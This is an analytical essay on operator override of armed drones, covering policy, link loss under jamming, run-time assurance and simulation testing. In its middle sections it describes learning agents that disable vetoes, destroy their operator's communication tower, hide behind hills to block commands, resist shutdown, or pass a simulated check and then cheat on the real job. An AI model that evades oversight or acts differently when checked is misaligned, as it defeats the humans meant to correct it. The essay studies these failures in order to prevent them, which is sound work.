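The crew of an armed aircraft also has to decide in advance whether an attack goes ahead if the link fails. If it fails before an operator has selected a target, the cautious plan is to disarm the weapon and fly to a site the crew has chosen. If it fails after selection, the operator's approval may still be valid for a few minutes, depending on how fast the target can move. If it fails during the dive, only seconds are left before the strike.

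A link can fail during the dive without any enemy action. Over smooth ground, a direct radio link reaches roughly to the horizon, which is 71 kilometres away from a height of 400 metres but only 11 kilometres away from a height of 10 metres. A munition attacking 30 kilometres from its operator therefore loses contact at a height of about 70 metres, ignoring the height of the operator's antenna and the bending of radio waves. In a vertical dive at 40 metres per second, this happens less than two seconds before impact, when it is already too late to abort. In a ten-degree dive at the same speed, the last 70 metres of height take ten seconds, and the operator loses contact for the whole period in which an abort could have worked. A satellite link or a relay aircraft overhead would avoid this.

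If the data link fails while a munition is diving, neither aborting nor continuing is safe. A munition that aborts carries its warhead past the target to somewhere nobody selected, and one that continues may hit a bus that has just arrived at the target.

### What the rules require

The US Department of Defense once set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09. The weapons had to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this rule, a munition could finish an attack on the operator's target but could not select another.

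The 2023 version, now in force, does not contain that clause. It instead exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, reads the new wording as clarifying that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review.

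Little has changed for a drone deliberately built to pick new targets after losing its link, because it needs senior approval under either version. The change weakens the rule more for a drone that picks new targets by accident. The old clause named a condition and a forbidden behaviour, so a tester could cut the link and watch what happened. The new wording depends on what the weapon's makers and users intend.

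Other parts of the 2023 directive fill some of the gap. A weapon with no link to an operator must stop if it cannot finish within its time and area limits, but it may continue while it is still inside them.

The directive also counts jamming, which blocks signals with radio interference, among the causes of a weapon "failure". Taken literally, this means it must be possible to stop an operator-supervised weapon even while an enemy is jamming it. A weapon far from its operator can meet that standard only by stopping itself. But the directive also says that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so the department has not adopted stopping as its general response.

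According to Scharre, the 2012 exemption from senior review covered supervised autonomous defensive weapons only when people were in the same place and could shut them down by hand. The 2023 version also covers weapons elsewhere on a network and those defending uncrewed vehicles, for which the override may depend entirely on the data link.

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) in the U.S. Senate in June. The bill, now before Congress, would require "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" when autonomous systems are degraded, under attack, jammed or spoofed (fed false signals). The requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design".

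Manual control works well when interference affects the aircraft's navigation but not its command link, because the operator can steer by the video. If the interference blocks the command link, a distant operator cannot take control, and the bill does not specify what the weapon should do. The qualifying phrase also lets the maker of a munition with no link argue that manual control does not suit its design.

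The 2012 clause covered fewer weapons, but it worked without a link. A stronger rule would combine the two, requiring manual control while the link works and allowing no new targets when it doesn't. The Pentagon has had an opportunity to restore the clause in the review ordered by President Trump, which was due by early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

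### Jamming pushes the choice on board

A military whose drones keep losing their links has a strong reason to make them less dependent on those links. Andreas Hellander says that "[r]esilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity" (Collins, 2026, *Future of battlefield AI must be built for disconnection*). He runs Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that makes small AI models for drones and other equipment.

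Designing a minefield-mapping drone to operate without its data link has few drawbacks, but when the drone is armed, the interference that makes onboard targeting attractive also prevents the operator from correcting that targeting.

In an invented example, a force launches 1,000 munitions. 500 keep their links throughout, 300 lose them after an operator has selected a target, and 200 lose them before. Operators select the wrong target 5% of the time, and with a working link they call off 60% of those mistaken attacks. When the software selects a target alone, it is wrong 10% of the time. The example ignores valid attacks that operators call off by mistake.

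| What a munition does without a link | Attacks begun | Wrong attacks that strike |
|---|---|---|
| Always aborts | 500 | 10 |
| Finishes only on a target the operator selected | 800 | 25 |
| Also selects targets itself | 1,000 | 45 |

Moving from the first rule to the second adds 300 attacks and 15 wrong strikes, or one wrong strike for every 20 extra attacks. Moving to the third adds 200 attacks and 20 wrong strikes, or one for every 10.

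The enemy can change these proportions with jamming. If it cuts every link before an operator has selected a target, the first two rules produce no attacks, while the third produces 1,000, of which 100 are wrong. The pressure to let software choose targets is therefore greatest when operators cannot call off a wrong attack.

### How far militaries have gone

Terminal guidance is the smallest step. The operator marks a target on the video, and the munition follows that image to impact even if the link fails. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could do this, according to Just Security. 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Scaleout, says that Ukrainian forces already use similar onboard software in cheap loitering munitions, but it does not identify a model or strike. A person still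 selects the target, and jamming removes only the last chance to call off the attack. But nobody can then correct the tracking software if it switches from a tank to the lorry beside it.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb went somewhat further, because its drones could also identify and prioritise targets. Published descriptions do not establish how many drones, if any, completed an attack after losing contact. Parked aircraft were also unusually well suited to this method. A column of tanks can scatter, but a parked aircraft is likely to be in the same place a minute later, and little else on an airfield looks like one.

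The Russian V2U may have gone further. Just Security reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025, that Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, and that it can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. Ukraine has expert knowledge of the weapons used against it, but its account may be biased because it is at war with Russia. A captured V2U with suitable software would be evidence only that the weapon could select a target. As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, only records of a given strike could establish whether the weapon selected the target itself.

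The best-described case is a demonstration in Sweden in January 2026, which reached the wider press in September. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), which relays a TechRadar article, describes a small ALMA drone, made by BAE Systems and running Scaleout's software, over a snow-covered range. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission's limits and pressed the start button. The headline of the article, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), adds that the drone relied on a map a human had drawn.

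The headline of Downing (2026), *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, refers to drones that require "zero external comms". That describes what the software needs, but the drone in the test had a data link that stayed up throughout. A pilot also stood by and never intervened. The demonstration therefore showed that a small onboard computer can choose a target and attack it, but not what the drone would do under jamming. A single successful strike is also very little evidence of how often the software chooses wrongly. According to InternetUA, BAE's press release on the event did not mention the strike.

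Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone in that test was probably an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, because the pilot could have intervened. If jamming had cut the link halfway through, the drone would have kept flying with the same software but without a supervisor.

### Limits set before launch

The usual answer to this conflict, as for combat too fast for a human to veto, is to limit the weapon's area, time and target type, and to have it abort if it cannot stay within those limits. Scharre concludes that the 2023 directive already rules out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Such limits work without a data link, but each has a drawback.

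To stay inside the area the commander approved, the weapon needs an accurate position, and interference may affect satellite navigation as well as the command link. Suppose that without satellites its position error grows by 1% of the distance flown. After 20 kilometres it could be 200 metres off. If the approved area is a square one kilometre across, the weapon would have to keep 200 metres from every edge to guarantee that it stayed inside. That leaves a square 600 metres across, or 36% of the approved area.

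Approval to attack can be set to expire after a fixed time. An onboard clock can enforce this limit without a data link, but it can't detect events such as a ceasefire. If the approval lasts an hour from launch and a ceasefire begins after ten minutes, the weapon can go on attacking for another 50 minutes. A shorter approval reduces that danger, but more weapons will return without having found a target.

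Limiting the type of target works best for targets with a distinctive signature. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, attacks radars by homing in on their transmissions, including radars whose position was unknown at launch. A radar's signal is harder to confuse with something harmless than a lorry's outline is, but it does not show whether the radar is next to a hospital.

If a weapon aborts by default when it loses its link, an enemy who learns this can protect a target by jamming the area around it. Commanders will then want to remove the default, and their case will be stronger if the jamming is more effective. The weapon also has to go somewhere after it aborts, so all the problems of holding, returning and landing apply here too.

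These drawbacks are easiest to accept when a person has already selected the target and the limits only have to keep the weapon from straying from it. When the limits replace that selection, a mistake in any of them can cause a wrong attack that nobody can stop. That is a good reason to treat the 2012 clause as the minimum for attacks on ground targets. Defence against incoming missiles is different because the targets are objects in flight and, if the weapon aborts, the people it protects may be hit.

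### Who may send the stop command

An enemy could also send a remote stop command, so the aircraft has to authenticate it by checking a cryptographic proof that the command is current and comes from an authorised operator. The Department of Defense requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that outsiders could do by interfering with a weapon.

Authentication also keeps out some people who ought to be able to stop an attack. An infantry unit that sees a friendly munition diving towards it cannot stop it without the right key. Giving the key to more units would prevent some of these accidents, but an enemy who captured one console could then stop many more drones. Designers can limit the damage, usually to a failed mission, by using separate keys for stopping and firing, so that whoever steals the stop key cannot order an attack that may kill people.

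Authenticating commands with a key does not protect against loss of the link. If a weapon aborts when it loses its link, an enemy can stop it by jamming, without forging a command. If it carries on, the operator's genuine stop command cannot reach it while the link is down.

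## Automatic protections and learned controllers that resist the operator's input

Software on board an aircraft can prevent a command from taking effect even when the command arrives intact. Engineers sometimes design software to do this, for instance to keep an aircraft from flying into a hill. A controller trained by trial and error might also learn to avoid the operator's commands without anybody intending it.

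### A monitor and a backup

Deliberate protections often take the form of run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a filter on the commands of a primary controller, which may be a person, an autopilot or a neural network. The filter passes safe commands unchanged and replaces unsafe ones.

Suppose a survey drone must stay above 100 metres and is descending at 20 metres per second. Its backup controller does only one thing, which is to pull up with an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. Stopping the descent takes four seconds and 40 metres of height (the speed squared, divided by twice the acceleration). Ten times a second, a monitor goes through these steps:

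1. It predicts how high the drone will be at the next check, two metres lower, and how low it would go if the backup took over then.
2. It compares that lowest point with the floor. At 143 metres the answer is 101, so the descent may continue. At 141 metres the answer is 99, which is too low.
3. It switches to the backup immediately, at 141 metres, and the drone levels out at 101.
4. It hands control back once the drone has climbed to, say, 120 metres.

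If the monitor returned control as soon as the descent stopped, a primary controller that was still commanding a dive would trigger the backup repeatedly.

The monitor has to look ahead because a drone can be above the floor and already certain to break through it. At 130 metres and the same speed, this drone could not level out above 90 metres. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not crashed but cannot stop in time. Some filters are gentler and change a command only as much as necessary. At 120 metres, such a filter would limit this drone's descent to about 14 metres per second.

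The main advantage is that engineers can concentrate their proofs on the monitor and the backup, which are much simpler than the primary controller, and don't have to repeat those proofs when they update the primary. This makes it easier to flight-test experimental controllers, such as the AI pilots that have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller.

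The guarantee depends on how accurately the monitor models the aircraft. If ice on the wings reduces the pull-up to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 50 metres to level out and sinks to 91 metres. A ten-metre safety margin would prevent this, but it would also stop an operator from descending slowly to 105 metres to inspect a roof.

The limit must also be something the aircraft can measure. The monitor can use an altimeter to detect that the drone is near its minimum altitude, but no comparably simple instrument can distinguish a tractor from a rocket launcher.

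### The F-16's ground-collision system

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times. At about the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Much like a drone operator whose override does not work, the instructor could see the problem and say what to do about it but could not control the jet.

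Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of ground heights. It prompts the pilot first. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists its three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not lose control of the aircraft or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot.
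2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, fight and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives two reasons why such a system makes preventing collisions its last priority. First, if the system cannot verify a sensor reading of which way is up, it switches itself off, because it might otherwise steer a healthy aircraft into the ground. Second, if it pulls up when there is no danger, pilots will turn it off and lose all protection, so it waits until almost the last moment to act.

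Defence Blog reported in 2020 that the system needs no action from the pilot, but that the pilot can override it. An unconscious pilot cannot override it, so the recovery goes ahead.

The developers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that developed the system, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. These results are strong, but a count of saves doesn't include unnecessary pull-ups, which affect whether pilots leave the system on.

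The technology worked by the early 1990s, more than 20 years before the Air Force fielded it. According to Shapiro, the programme stopped because of a flawed analysis of accidents. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, redid the analysis using accident rates per flying hour. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who had worked on the system, said that pilots resisted it because it took control away from them (quoted in Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*).

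### Who should have the last word

The case for letting software overrule a person is strong in collision avoidance. Pilots almost never want to hit the ground, the software can measure the danger, and a person may have too little time to respond. An unnecessary pull-up usually wastes a few seconds.

Weapon release differs on most of these points. Software cannot measure whether a target is legitimate the way it measures height, and a wrong strike cannot be undone. It therefore makes sense to let either the operator or the software block a strike. The software may block one that the operator has ordered, for example because the target lies outside the approved area, but it should never carry out one that the operator has refused. If the operator does not respond, a pull-up should go ahead but a weapon should not fire, at least where there is time to ask.

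Adding a second check that can refuse attacks also blocks more of the right ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed attacks, the operator let four of the ten wrong ones through and blocked about 50 right ones. Suppose an automatic check, independent of the operator, blocks half of the wrong attacks that reach it and 5% of the right ones. The number of wrong attacks that get through falls from four to two, but the number of right attacks blocked rises to about 97. The second check is probably worthwhile only for weapons that can try again.

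Drones also complicate the rule for collision avoidance, because their operators sometimes want them to hit the ground. An operator might steer a failing drone into an empty field to keep it away from a town, or divert a munition into a hillside to abort an attack. An altitude floor that nobody could switch off would prevent both. Over a slow link, a last-moment override may arrive after the pull-up is finished, so the operator needs to lower the floor or disable the protection beforehand. The display should then show what protection this removes, as it should for Watchkeeper's Master Override.

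### The drone that attacked its operator

Hamilton was the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations when he spoke at that conference, which the Royal Aeronautical Society held in London in May 2023. He is better known for another remark he made there, about a drone trained in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision. In his account, the drone scored points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator, who sometimes told it not to. After trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's commands.

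None of this happened, even in a simulator. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) reports that the society added a correction on 2 June. Hamilton said that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, although he considered the outcome plausible.

An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation took place and suggested that the remarks were taken out of context (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). The claim about context fits poorly with the original quotation, "We were training it in simulation", and Hamilton's own explanation fits better.

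The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves, but the incentive it describes is real. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, receives points and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Suppose it earns 10 points for each target destroyed, and the operator vetoes 30% of the targets. It then earns an average of 7 points per target if it obeys and 10 if it disables the veto.

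A penalty of 100 points for harming the operator would outweigh the gain only on missions with 33 or fewer targets, because disabling the veto gains 3 points per target. A much larger penalty would prevent attacks on the operator, but the software could still gain 3 points per target by destroying the tower, which carries no penalty. If the designers penalised that too, the software could gain by flying where the link fails or by striking before the veto arrives.

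Rewarding obedience is also hard to get right. If an obeyed veto earns 10 points, the software gains nothing by either disabling the veto or leaving it alone. If an obeyed veto earns 12, the software does best by proposing targets the operator is sure to refuse, such as school buses. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems for learning software, describes the aim as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

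A better fix is to award points only for targets the operator has approved. The software would then earn nothing by cutting the link, since no approvals could arrive. It could still gain by getting the operator to approve the wrong targets, for instance by choosing a camera angle that makes a tractor look like a launcher.

### What training would need to produce this

Several conditions have to hold before training could produce the behaviour in Hamilton's story.

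- The score must count targets that the operator refused.
- The weapon must be able to fire without approval. Destroying the tower helps only if silence counts as permission.
- The simulator must include the operator or the tower as something the drone can hit, and vetoes must stop when it does.
- The training must come across the trick. If random exploration hits the tower once in a million missions, a training run of 100,000 missions has only about a 10% chance of finding it.
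- The training method must treat vetoes as part of the task. Some methods do not.

A competent team could easily avoid the first three, at least in the dramatic version, but a less dramatic version is more likely to go unnoticed. For example, a realistic simulator might include hills that block the radio link, so that vetoes don't reach a drone behind them, and a score that counts every target destroyed. Through exploration, the drone would quickly learn to use the hills. It would attack nobody on its own side, but it would tend to fly low through valleys before striking, and a reviewer might mistake that for good tactics.

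Software that plans ahead would not need to discover by chance how to resist the operator's input. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a theorem, based on the work of Elliott Thornley, about agents that predict the results of their actions and have consistent preferences. Such an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and it will cause the button to be pressed if it prefers being shut down. The theorem does not show that a particular trained controller has such preferences. Recent evidence on general-purpose AI models is mixed. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that none of seven models complied with stop requests in every scenario, though refusals were uncommon overall.

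### Training that ignores interruptions

One theoretical remedy is to choose a training method that ignores interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) call a learning agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it still learns the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted again. Such an agent has no incentive to disable the off switch, because it acts as though the switch will never be used.

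The paper compared two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, which both estimate how many points each action will lead to. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for reaching its target. If it flies straight there, 30% of the time the operator forces it to turn away and it earns nothing. It can also disable the veto first, which loses it one point but guarantees the 10.

Q-learning values a step by the best action that could follow, even if the operator prevents that action. It values the direct route at 10 and the detour at 9, so it doesn't learn to get around the veto. Sarsa instead uses the action that actually follows, including forced turns, so it values the direct route at 7 and learns to take the detour. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change makes Sarsa safe too. After an interruption, the modified version learns from the action it would have chosen rather than the one imposed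 on it.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested Q-learning, both forms of Sarsa, and an evolutionary method, which tries many variants of a controller and favours those with the highest total score. In the first test, an agent on a small grid could disable an off switch on its way to a goal. In the second, the agent could earn a small reward by drinking whisky, but the whisky then made many of its moves random.

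| Training method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, modified to ignore interruptions | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, learning from what actually happens | Yes | No |
| Evolutionary method | Yes | No |

Agents whose training led them to leave the off switch alone also ignored the damage from the whisky, because in both cases something other than the agent was changing its actions. A drone trained in the same way might leave the operator's veto alone but fail to learn that flying through hail damages its controls. Langlois and Everitt note that designers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the off switch as an interruption.

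In a third test, the agent could do a job honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring, either in a simulator or for real. Cheating on the real job earned the most points. But whenever the agent chose the real job, a supervisor first checked what it would do in the simulator, and aborted the job if it would cheat there. In all 100 training runs, the evolutionary method produced an agent that was honest in the simulator and cheated on the real job. Q-learning produced agents that tried to cheat in both places and were caught.

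The problem was a simplified one with three states, and the agent could tell which state it was in. In a drone programme, the equivalent conditions to look for are that passing a simulated check earns reward during training and that the controller can distinguish the simulator from a real flight. If both hold, a pass may show only that the controller has learned to pass the simulated check.

The proofs that Q-learning and a modified Sarsa are safely interruptible rely on assumptions that a real drone cannot meet. The agent must try every action in every situation again and again, and must always be able to get from any situation to any other. A drone that has hit the ground cannot return to its earlier situations, although a simulator can reset it. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly and is common in robotics, can easily be made safely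 interruptible.

Their most important assumption is that the score is correct. In Hamilton's story the score was wrong, as the vetoes showed. A safely interruptible drone would accept every veto but keep proposing the same bad 30% of targets.

### Treating a veto as information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the opposite idea, that a machine can learn from a veto. It models a robot designed to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

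Suppose a drone's software estimates a 70% chance that a strike is worth 10 points to the commander, and a 30% chance that it is a mistake worth minus 10. The software's choices then have these average values:

- acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
- switching off: 0
- asking an operator who never errs: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The software does better here by leaving the operator in charge, because a veto prevents a loss. In Hamilton's story, a veto only cost the software points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, asking the human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

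Real operators make mistakes. The operator in the earlier example vetoed 60% of wrong attacks and 5% of right ones. Asking that operator is worth 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 10, or about 5.5, which is still more than the 4 from acting at once. But if the software estimates a 99% chance that the strike is right, acting at once is worth 9.8 and asking is worth about 9.4. The software would then score higher by bypassing the operator, unless a wrong strike loses more than about 82 points, roughly eight times what a right one gains.

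Bypassing the human is sometimes better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But overconfident software is dangerous. If it reports 99% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, it will bypass the operator when it most needs correcting. Designers cannot solve this by making the software uncertain about everything, because a drone that is too uncertain about what its operator wants is of little use.

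The robot in the game also makes only one decision and has no other way to learn what the human wants. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot may have reason not to defer even to a rational human when each has information the other lacks. In its example, a program can tell which version of an operating system some code works with, and the user knows which version the computer has. It can then be best for the program to act without asking in some cases. A drone and its operator are often in a similar position, since the drone has the camera's view and the operator may know that a friendly patrol has moved.

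The hardest assumption to meet is that the robot's goal already matches what the human wants. Training a controller to score points doesn't ensure that, so an armed drone also needs a veto that works whatever its controller has learned. The veto can act directly on the arming circuit, through a receiver that the learned software cannot command. A simple monitor can disarm the weapon to enforce the approved area and the Pentagon's 2012 rule against choosing new targets without a link to the operator. Flying behind a hill to block the signal would then give the drone no extra strikes.

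The monitor should follow fixed rules, because a controller may learn to fool a trained one. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a learning agent found ways to fool a filter trained to block dangerous actions. Even a perfect monitor can affect what the controller learns. If it stops every steep dive in training without deducting points, the controller may never learn to pull up by itself, and its simulator record will look as good as that of a controller that did learn.

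## What a simulated test can establish

Testers cannot send live munitions towards a bus full of people to find out how often operators call off the attack, and they cannot wait for enough link failures, sensor faults and mistaken targets to occur on their own. Much of the evidence about overrides therefore has to come from simulators, and its value depends on what the testers simulated and what they want to conclude.

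### Kinds of simulated test

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) sorts tests by which parts are real. A live test uses actual systems in a real environment. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated systems, and in a constructive simulation the people are simulated too. A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real equipment to a simulated world. A mixed test combines live and simulated parts. For example, a real drone might fly over an empty range while its computer receives data about a simulated convoy.

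| Kind of test | What is real | What it can show about an abort | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive simulation | At most the drone's software | How often an abort works across thousands of ranges, speeds and delays | Whether a person would have ordered it |
| Virtual simulation | The operator and often the console | How quickly people notice a problem and respond | Whether a real radio would deliver the command |
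| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Equipment such as the flight computer and arming circuit | Whether the circuit disarms, and how long it takes | Whether it also works in a vibrating aircraft behind a hill |
| Mixed live-virtual test | A flying drone and its link | Whether the command works in flight, with nobody at risk near the target | How the camera would see a real target |

Constructive simulations often run faster than real time, so they can produce many results, but the guidebook warns that some decision-making software works properly only at its normal speed. A virtual simulation cannot run faster than its human operator. One person flying 20-minute missions for eight hours a day completes 24 and would need 34 years to reach 300,000. If a manufacturer reports 300,000 clean runs, the operator was almost certainly software.

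### Verification, validation and accreditation

The US military requires three steps before it relies on a simulator, and the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) explains them. Verification checks whether the programmers built the model correctly. If the design specifies a link delay of two seconds, the software should produce a two-second delay. Validation checks whether the model matches reality, where the delay might be three seconds. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose.

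A simulator accredited for one purpose can be unsuitable for another. One that teaches crews to land a drone may model crosswinds very well but not model jamming at all, which makes it useless for estimating how often an abort command gets through. The department's rules for operational testing require new accreditation for each new use, although earlier work can shorten the process.

Fidelity is how closely a simulator resembles the real thing, and validity is how well a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. Higher fidelity often improves validity, but only if the added detail affects the answer. A simulator used to study lost links needs accurate hills and antennas, but its images don't have to look realistic. Realistic images are necessary for testing whether software confuses tractors with launchers, though the antennas hardly matter in that case.

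### The wrong question in a good simulator

Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX show that a detailed simulator can be used to test the wrong thing. The airliner has pilots on board, but the tests, like those of a drone operator's override, concerned whether people would stop automation that was doing something dangerous.

The aircraft had a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose when a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing used an engineering flight simulator to study what pilots would do if MCAS acted when it should not. The testers moved the simulated stabiliser at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would have. The pilots could feel the increased force on the control column, see the trim wheel turning and tell that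 the nose was dropping.

The testers did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this. In 2018 and 2019, two flights crashed, killing 346 people, after a false sensor reading activated MCAS. On both flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, while alerts or instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement and follow the procedure for stopping it, but these pilots did not respond as assumed. On the first flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered almost every push without cutting off the stabiliser's motor.

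Boeing needed to know what pilots would do when the stabiliser moved amid several alarms. The simulator may have reproduced the stabiliser perfectly, but the tests showed only whether pilots could handle its movement when nothing else seemed wrong. Feeding in a false sensor reading might have helped, though a more detailed model of the stabiliser would not have.

Boeing had used the tests to justify rating the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". That rating determined how much protection the design needed. The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports, but its central finding is about what Boeing left out of the tests, and Boeing confirmed the omission.

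### From a pass to fitness for use

"It passed in simulation, so it is fit for use" sounds like one step, but it relies on at least six premises:

1. The simulator reproduces what matters.
2. The score captures the harm.
3. There were enough trials.
4. The scenarios represent the field.
5. The fielded version is the tested one.
6. Operators behave as they did in the test.

In engineering, an assurance case is a written argument that breaks a claim such as "this drone is safe to field" into smaller claims, gives the evidence for each, and records the objections. If one of the smaller claims is false, the conclusion may no longer follow, however strong the evidence for the others.

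### Does the simulator reproduce what matters?

The best evidence that a simulator is accurate comes from running the same test in the simulator and on a range. If aborts take 1.8 seconds on average in the simulator and 1.9 on the range, the simulator is probably good enough for estimating delay. Testers should compare the spread as well as the average, because a good average can hide a few aborts that come too late.

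Similar failure rates can also have different causes. Suppose 20 of every 100 aborts fail in the simulator, 18 because the operator notices too late and 2 because the link drops. On the range, 20 also fail, but the operator causes 4 and the link 16. A manufacturer relying on the simulator would improve the display when the radio was the main problem. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) guards against this by comparing the stages at which simulated and real robot trials stop.

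For each comparison, the same paper uses 20 simulated and 20 real scores, and treats their averages as consistent if the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. This test is weak if each trial can only pass or fail. If 60% of trials pass in the simulator and 40% in reality, it would miss the gap about three times in four. Finding no significant difference therefore does not show that there is none, especially when live tests are scarce.

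The Department of Defense's simulation guidebook advises testers to decide how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to detect it. In one of its examples, a missile's miss distance has a standard deviation of 10 metres, and only a change of at least 5 metres matters. Even with unlimited simulated shots, testers would need about 32 live ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-metre error in the simulator at the usual 5% significance level, and nearly 800 to detect a 1-metre error.

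The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that software that learned from examples can react to image features that people would never notice. A simulated lorry that looks perfect to a tester may lack the faint sensor noise that the drone's software relies on. Small errors in timing can also change what the software does. The guidebook therefore recommends running the drone's actual software on the operating system and processors it will use in service, because any other setup may miss important failures.

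### Does the score capture the harm?

A drone that never attacks anything would complete 300,000 missions without one unintended engagement. A test of an armed drone therefore needs at least two scores, one for making the attacks it should and one for avoiding the attacks it should not.

The Department of Defense's AI guidebook gives a similar example, a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. It would almost always be right, but it would be useless. The guidebook adds that using the wrong measure can do more harm than using none, partly because developers train software to improve its score. If the score includes only vehicles destroyed, a strike that also kills a passing cyclist counts as a complete success.

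In a simulator, the true identity of every object is known, which is an advantage over a real battlefield, where nobody may ever learn whether a burnt-out vehicle was a launcher or a tractor. But a simulator can count only the harm that its designers included, so if they left out the people inside buildings, it will record no deaths among them.

"Mission completed" is a poor score for overrides because it counts a correct veto as a failure. It is better to record, for each mistaken attack, whether the operator noticed, when the override command was sent, whether it arrived and whether the weapon disarmed. To check the scoring, testers can ask commanders, lawyers and operators to judge a sample of recorded missions without seeing the scores, then look for missions that scored well but horrified these reviewers, which would show that the scoring is wrong.

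### Were there enough trials?

Suppose a drone completes a number of trials, n, without a failure, and its true chance of failing in each trial is p. If the trials are independent, the chance of a completely clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. They recommended it for samples of more than 30.

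| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5%, or 1 in 20 |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

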